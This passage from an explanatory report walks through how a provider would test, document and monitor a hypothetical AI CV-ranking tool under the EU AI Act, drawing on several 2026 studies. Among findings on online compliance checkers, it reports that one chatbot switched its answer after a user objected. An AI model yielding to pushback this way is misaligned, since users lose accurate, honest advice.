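The names in the sixth column help meet the requirement in Article 17(1)(m) for an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 17(1)(d) also requires the company to specify how often it will test before, during and after development.

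The company will sell the tool only if it passes every test. Staff may repair and retest it, but no more than twice per scenario, to limit lucky passes. Only the head of compliance, who has no sales target, may change a threshold, and must give a reason in writing. Without these rules, the people under most pressure to release the tool would decide whether a score of 58% is close enough to a threshold of 60%.

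### One failed test, from redesign to warning

In the second test, each of the 20 recruiters has an hour to review 60 applications. The company has put five well-qualified applicants near the bottom of each ranking. The recruiters pick out 42 of these 100 applicants, so the tool fails the test.

According to the logs, nobody opened the files of 52 of the 58 applicants the recruiters missed, so poor judgement wasn't the main cause. The screen listed the top ten applicants first, with a button underneath that rejected everyone else.

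Article 9(5) puts design before warnings, so the company changes the tool instead of choosing the cheapest response, a line in the manual telling recruiters to open every file. It removes the button and hides the ranking until the recruiter has opened each application and marked it yes, no or maybe. The screen then shows the ranking and highlights applicants whose ranking conflicts with the recruiter's mark.

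For the retest, the company uses new recruiters and new CVs but keeps the same threshold. It also adds a second group that gets only half an hour, because customers have said that recruiters rarely get an hour.

| Version | Time for 60 applications | Rescued, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 60 minutes | 42 | Fail |
| New screen | 60 minutes | 76 | Pass |
| New screen | 30 minutes | 48 | Fail |
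| New screen with a second recruiter | 30 minutes, plus the second check | 75 | Pass |

The result of 76 passes comfortably. Each recruiter's five results tend to be alike, but even with a reasonable allowance for that, the lower end of the 95% range is about 64%.

Even if the company now wrote a one-hour minimum into the conditions of use, faster reviews would still be foreseeable misuse, so it adds a control. If a recruiter averages less than a minute per application, the tool holds the rejections until a second recruiter has checked them. In the second retest, 20 pairs of recruiters rescue 75 applicants, and the tool passes.

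The company waits until then to write the warning: "Allow at least one minute per application. In our tests, recruiters who had half that time missed about half of the well-qualified applicants whom the tool had ranked too low." It also adds a question to the test with 30 managers to see whether people understand the limit.

The repair makes the tool slower to use. At a minute each, 400 applications take six hours and 40 minutes, and some employers will question whether the tool was worth buying. A competitor that interprets Article 9 more narrowly could sell a faster one.

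Real examples of a complete cycle like this are scarce. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe one in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an emotion-recognition system from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. In the first assessment, they found too little data on race and age to tell whether the system was fair. They changed the data, retrained the model and found further faults in its consistency, documentation and testing, some of which a document review alone could have missed. The improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

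The exercise shows that a failed assessment can lead to a better system, but it is weak evidence that the result would satisfy an authority. Autischer and colleagues repaired and assessed the system themselves, and they had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They also conclude that such a catalogue can't replace harmonised standards. An earlier attempt produced only a list of faults because nobody still maintained the original software. The ranking tool's provider could also find a fault it can't fix if the fault lies inside the model it licenses.

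### Which document each result feeds

A test report that stays with the test team doesn't help the provider comply. The recruiter experiment feeds four documents or sets of records:

| Destination | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | The plan, the metric, the threshold, and signed and dated reports of all four results, including the two failures |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The one-minute limit, the 76% and the conditions in which the company measured it |
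| Human oversight file (Article 14) | The old and new screens, the reason for the change, and the rule on a second recruiter |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Who approved the release, how often the company repeats the experiment, and which changes trigger a retest |

The Act doesn't require a separate file for Article 14, so the company could keep those entries in the technical documentation. Under Article 17(1)(e), a provider that doesn't apply harmonised standards in full must also document how else it meets the requirements, so the company needs an entry for this while the standards are missing.

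The warning in the instructions has more legal force than an ordinary product warning, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. An employer that gives its recruiters half an hour may therefore itself be breaking the Act. This tempts providers to write strict limits that they know customers will ignore, such as five minutes per application, which would formally protect the provider but do little to protect anyone else.

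For other tests, Punzi and colleagues suggest evidence that a maker of recruitment software could file. To support its assumptions about what predicts success in a job, the company could keep the instructions it gives the language model and records of how the score changes when it removes one part of a CV. To show that it can cope with a supplier's errors, it could file its version controls, fallback plans and monitoring.

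Companies that build on another developer's model will be unable to obtain some evidence. Punzi and colleagues note that model developers have to give their customers only part of the documentation they must prepare for the AI Office and national authorities. If a national authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could therefore know more about the model than the company that signed the declaration of conformity.

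### Monitoring after release

The monitoring plan under Article 72 should check whether the test results hold up in real offices. For the ranking tool, the company might set four alarms:

| What the company tracks | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Batches reviewed faster than one application a minute | More than 10% at one employer | Ask the employer about workload |
| Batches stopped by the language check | More than 5% at one employer | Explain the limit, or consider supporting the language |
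| Agreement between recruiters and the tool's top ten | More than 95% over a quarter | Repeat the experiment with that employer's recruiters |
| Shortlisting of people with career breaks, relative to equally qualified others | Below 0.9 over a quarter | Look for bias and feedback loops |

Employers hold most of these data. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the tool and, where relevant, inform the provider. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short, because the feedback loop in the earlier example built up over five quarters and six months of logs would cover only two. The company should get customers to agree to send it quarterly totals, which it can keep for longer without keeping anyone's CV.

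Employers will probably report little misuse. Article 26(5) requires them to report a risk and suspend use when using the tool "in accordance with the instructions" may create that risk. An employer that ignores the instructions has no equally clear duty to report its own misuse, and would not want to. Applicants may be a better source of information about misuse than before, because Article 26(11) requires employers to tell them about the tool.

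Suppose that four months after release, logs from three employers show recruiters opening files exactly one minute apart. The recruiters have installed a browser extension that opens each application, waits and marks it "no". The redesign has created a misuse that nobody predicted, and the extension also defeats the rule on a second recruiter.

The company adds the extension to the scenario register, reproduces it in the test environment and measures how many good applicants it loses as a result. If the company has reason to consider that the tool no longer meets the requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool immediately. The company could require a short reason for each rejection and then repeat the recruiter experiment, but it should expect someone to automate the reasons.

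### Serious incidents

A hiring tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The definition in Article 3(49), in AGORA's copy, includes an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination against applicants would fit. The definition requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but does not apply that word to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so read literally, it could cover a single discriminatory rejection.

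Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The latter broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A faulty update to a hiring tool sold across the EU could qualify, so the company should prepare for the two-day limit.

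Suppose an update makes the tool classify maternity leave as unexplained absence, and 35 employers in six countries use it for a week before one of them notices. The company can send a short first report and complete it later. It must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should save a copy of the faulty version, since overwriting it may destroy the evidence, switch customers back to the old version, and tell the authority what it is doing.

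An employer that discovers the problem first must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

### Which changes require new tests?

Not every change means a new conformity assessment, but most mean some new tests.

| Change | Legal effect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Possibly a substantial modification, unless the company planned for it | All ten, plus every attack that ever worked |
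| New review screen | Depends on whether it affects compliance | The recruiter experiment, the email test and the test with managers |
| Support for Polish | New intended purpose, so probably a substantial modification | Ranking quality in Polish, the language check, and any test that uses CVs |
| Connection to another database | Usually none, if the documentation covers it | Blank dates and failed connections |
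| Applicants start using a popular new chatbot | None, since the tool hasn't changed | Ranking quality on recent CVs |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | None by itself | Hidden instructions |

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers will use the modified tool. For the ranking tool, the company does this by checking its own documentation again, so the main burden is the testing.

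The company can avoid some new assessments by planning ahead, since a change that it assessed in advance isn't substantial. Article 43(4) expressly exempts such changes to systems that continue to learn. The plan could describe how the company will replace the language model, what tests the new version must pass, and the thresholds for passing. The company must also list these planned changes in the instructions. "We will switch to better models as they appear" is probably too vague to count, though the Act doesn't specify how precise a plan must be.

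The last two rows of the table are the easiest to overlook because the company has changed nothing, so no release procedure will prompt a test. A simple remedy is to test on a fixed schedule, such as in the first week of each quarter.

### Turning legal requirements into technical checks

The company built its programme from misuse scenarios. Buscemi and colleagues published a method in December 2025 that starts from the law instead, and it is useful for finding gaps. It has four steps:

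- Group the Act's duties under eleven headings. Seven come from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the others are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping.
- Split each heading into smaller requirements, such as "robustness to attacks".
- Find a recognised source that describes how to check each one, for example an ISO standard or an auditors' manual, or research papers where no such source is specific enough.
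- Label each check by type and by target. A control examines a procedure or safeguard, while a test measures how the system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

The table shows four of the resulting checks.

| Requirement | Check | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks | Whether the provider uses red-teaming to find weaknesses | Test | Processes and final product |
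| Accuracy and uncertainty | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance | Test | Model |
| Fallback | Whether a person takes over when the system fails | Control | Processes and final product |
| Human oversight | Whether an operator can take control at any time | Control | Processes and final product |

If the company sorts its ten tests this way, it will find that nearly all of them examine the final product. None is a calibration test, which would check whether a candidate who scores 90 is better than one who scores 70.

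All seven of the method's checks for human oversight are controls, so none of them tests what overseers actually do. An assessor could confirm that recruiters using the old screen were able to open every file and overrule the ranking. The screen would therefore have passed, although those recruiters missed 58 of 100 good applicants. Anyone who adopts the method should add a test of how overseers behave.

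Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the method with one system from the car industry and describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They also allow different ways of splitting a requirement, so two assessors could draw up different lists for the same tool. That flexibility suits a law that covers uses as different as exams and border control, but it makes results harder to compare.

### Automated compliance checkers

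A small company may be tempted to rely on an online tool for this work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that claim to assess compliance with the Act. Eight were questionnaires, including the Commission's own, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as benchmark results.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, including one about a provider of software that screens CVs. They ran each scenario through the eight questionnaires and compared the contents of the 48 resulting reports. They also recorded which articles of the Act all 12 tools covered.

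The study gives no error rate because the researchers didn't try to establish the correct legal answer for every output, which can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. They did find clear mistakes. One questionnaire classed any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly called a system prohibited, but correctly called it high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

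For the ranking tool, the omissions matter more than the mistakes. Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on classification, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the Commission's, covered none of these articles. The company would confirm that its ranking tool is high-risk, which it already knew, but learn almost nothing about whether its testing is adequate.

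The reports also weren't much help as instructions. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 (76%) didn't tell the user to do anything specific. That share falls to 15% if a plain statement of a legal duty counts as an instruction.

A checker's output mostly repeats what the user typed, so it isn't evidence of compliance. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the input was complete or consistent. If the company ticks "yes" beside "Do humans oversee the system?", the report will reflect that answer whether recruiters rescue 76 good applicants or 42. A user can also rephrase the answers until the result improves. Two of the tools give a compliance score, which readers may mistake for a measurement.

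Several of the tools are offered only for classifying a system, which a questionnaire can do reasonably well. Tao and colleagues recommend using checkers for a first orientation, which seems right. They selected the 12 tools in September 2025, before the Omnibus, so users should also check that a tool has the new dates.

### Costs and relief for small firms

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure covers the extra cost of compliance as a whole, not just testing. The ranking tool's misuse programme could cost more than that by itself:

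| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 60 days of staff time at €500 | €30,000 |
| Four red-teamers for five days at €800 | €16,000 |
| 100 recruiters at €150 | €15,000 |
| 773 Polish CVs at €10 | €7,730 |
| 30 managers at €50 | €1,500 |
| Total | €70,230 |

The budget and the tool are both hypothetical, so the budget isn't evidence against the Commission's estimate. It does show that almost all the money would go on people's time. Rerunning the scripted tests after a model update might take five days and cost €2,500, whereas repeating the recruiter experiment would cost far more.

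A company that can't afford every test should begin with the email test. It might take two days of staff time, at a cost of €1,000, and the misuse it covers did far more harm than the Polish CVs in the earlier calculation. Cutting the Polish test from 773 CVs to 299 would save €4,740, but the company would be more likely to wrongly fail a good language check and have to test again.

The Omnibus gives smaller companies some relief. Recital 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends several measures to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but face similar administrative burdens. The main measures are these:

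- Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept.
- Small and medium-sized companies may follow simplified rules for parts of their quality management system. The original Act offered this only to the smallest firms, with fewer than ten employees.
- Both groups may scale their quality management to their size, provided that they keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires.
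- Small and medium-sized companies get priority access to regulatory sandboxes and pay lower fees for outside assessments. The lower fees don't help the ranking tool's provider, which assesses itself.

None of this reduces the testing, because under Article 63(2) the simplified quality rules don't exempt anyone from Articles 9 to 15, monitoring or incident reporting. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. That is accurate for testing, since a shorter form may save the company a few days of writing but the company still needs the 100 recruiters.

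One reason not to go further is that an applicant whom a recruiter rejects unread loses the same chance of a job whether the tool's maker has ten employees or 10,000. Sharing costs would help small firms without weakening the protection of applicants. For example, several makers of hiring tools could pay for one collection of Polish CVs or known attacks, and each run it on its own product. They couldn't share the recruiter experiment so easily, because its result depends on each company's screen.
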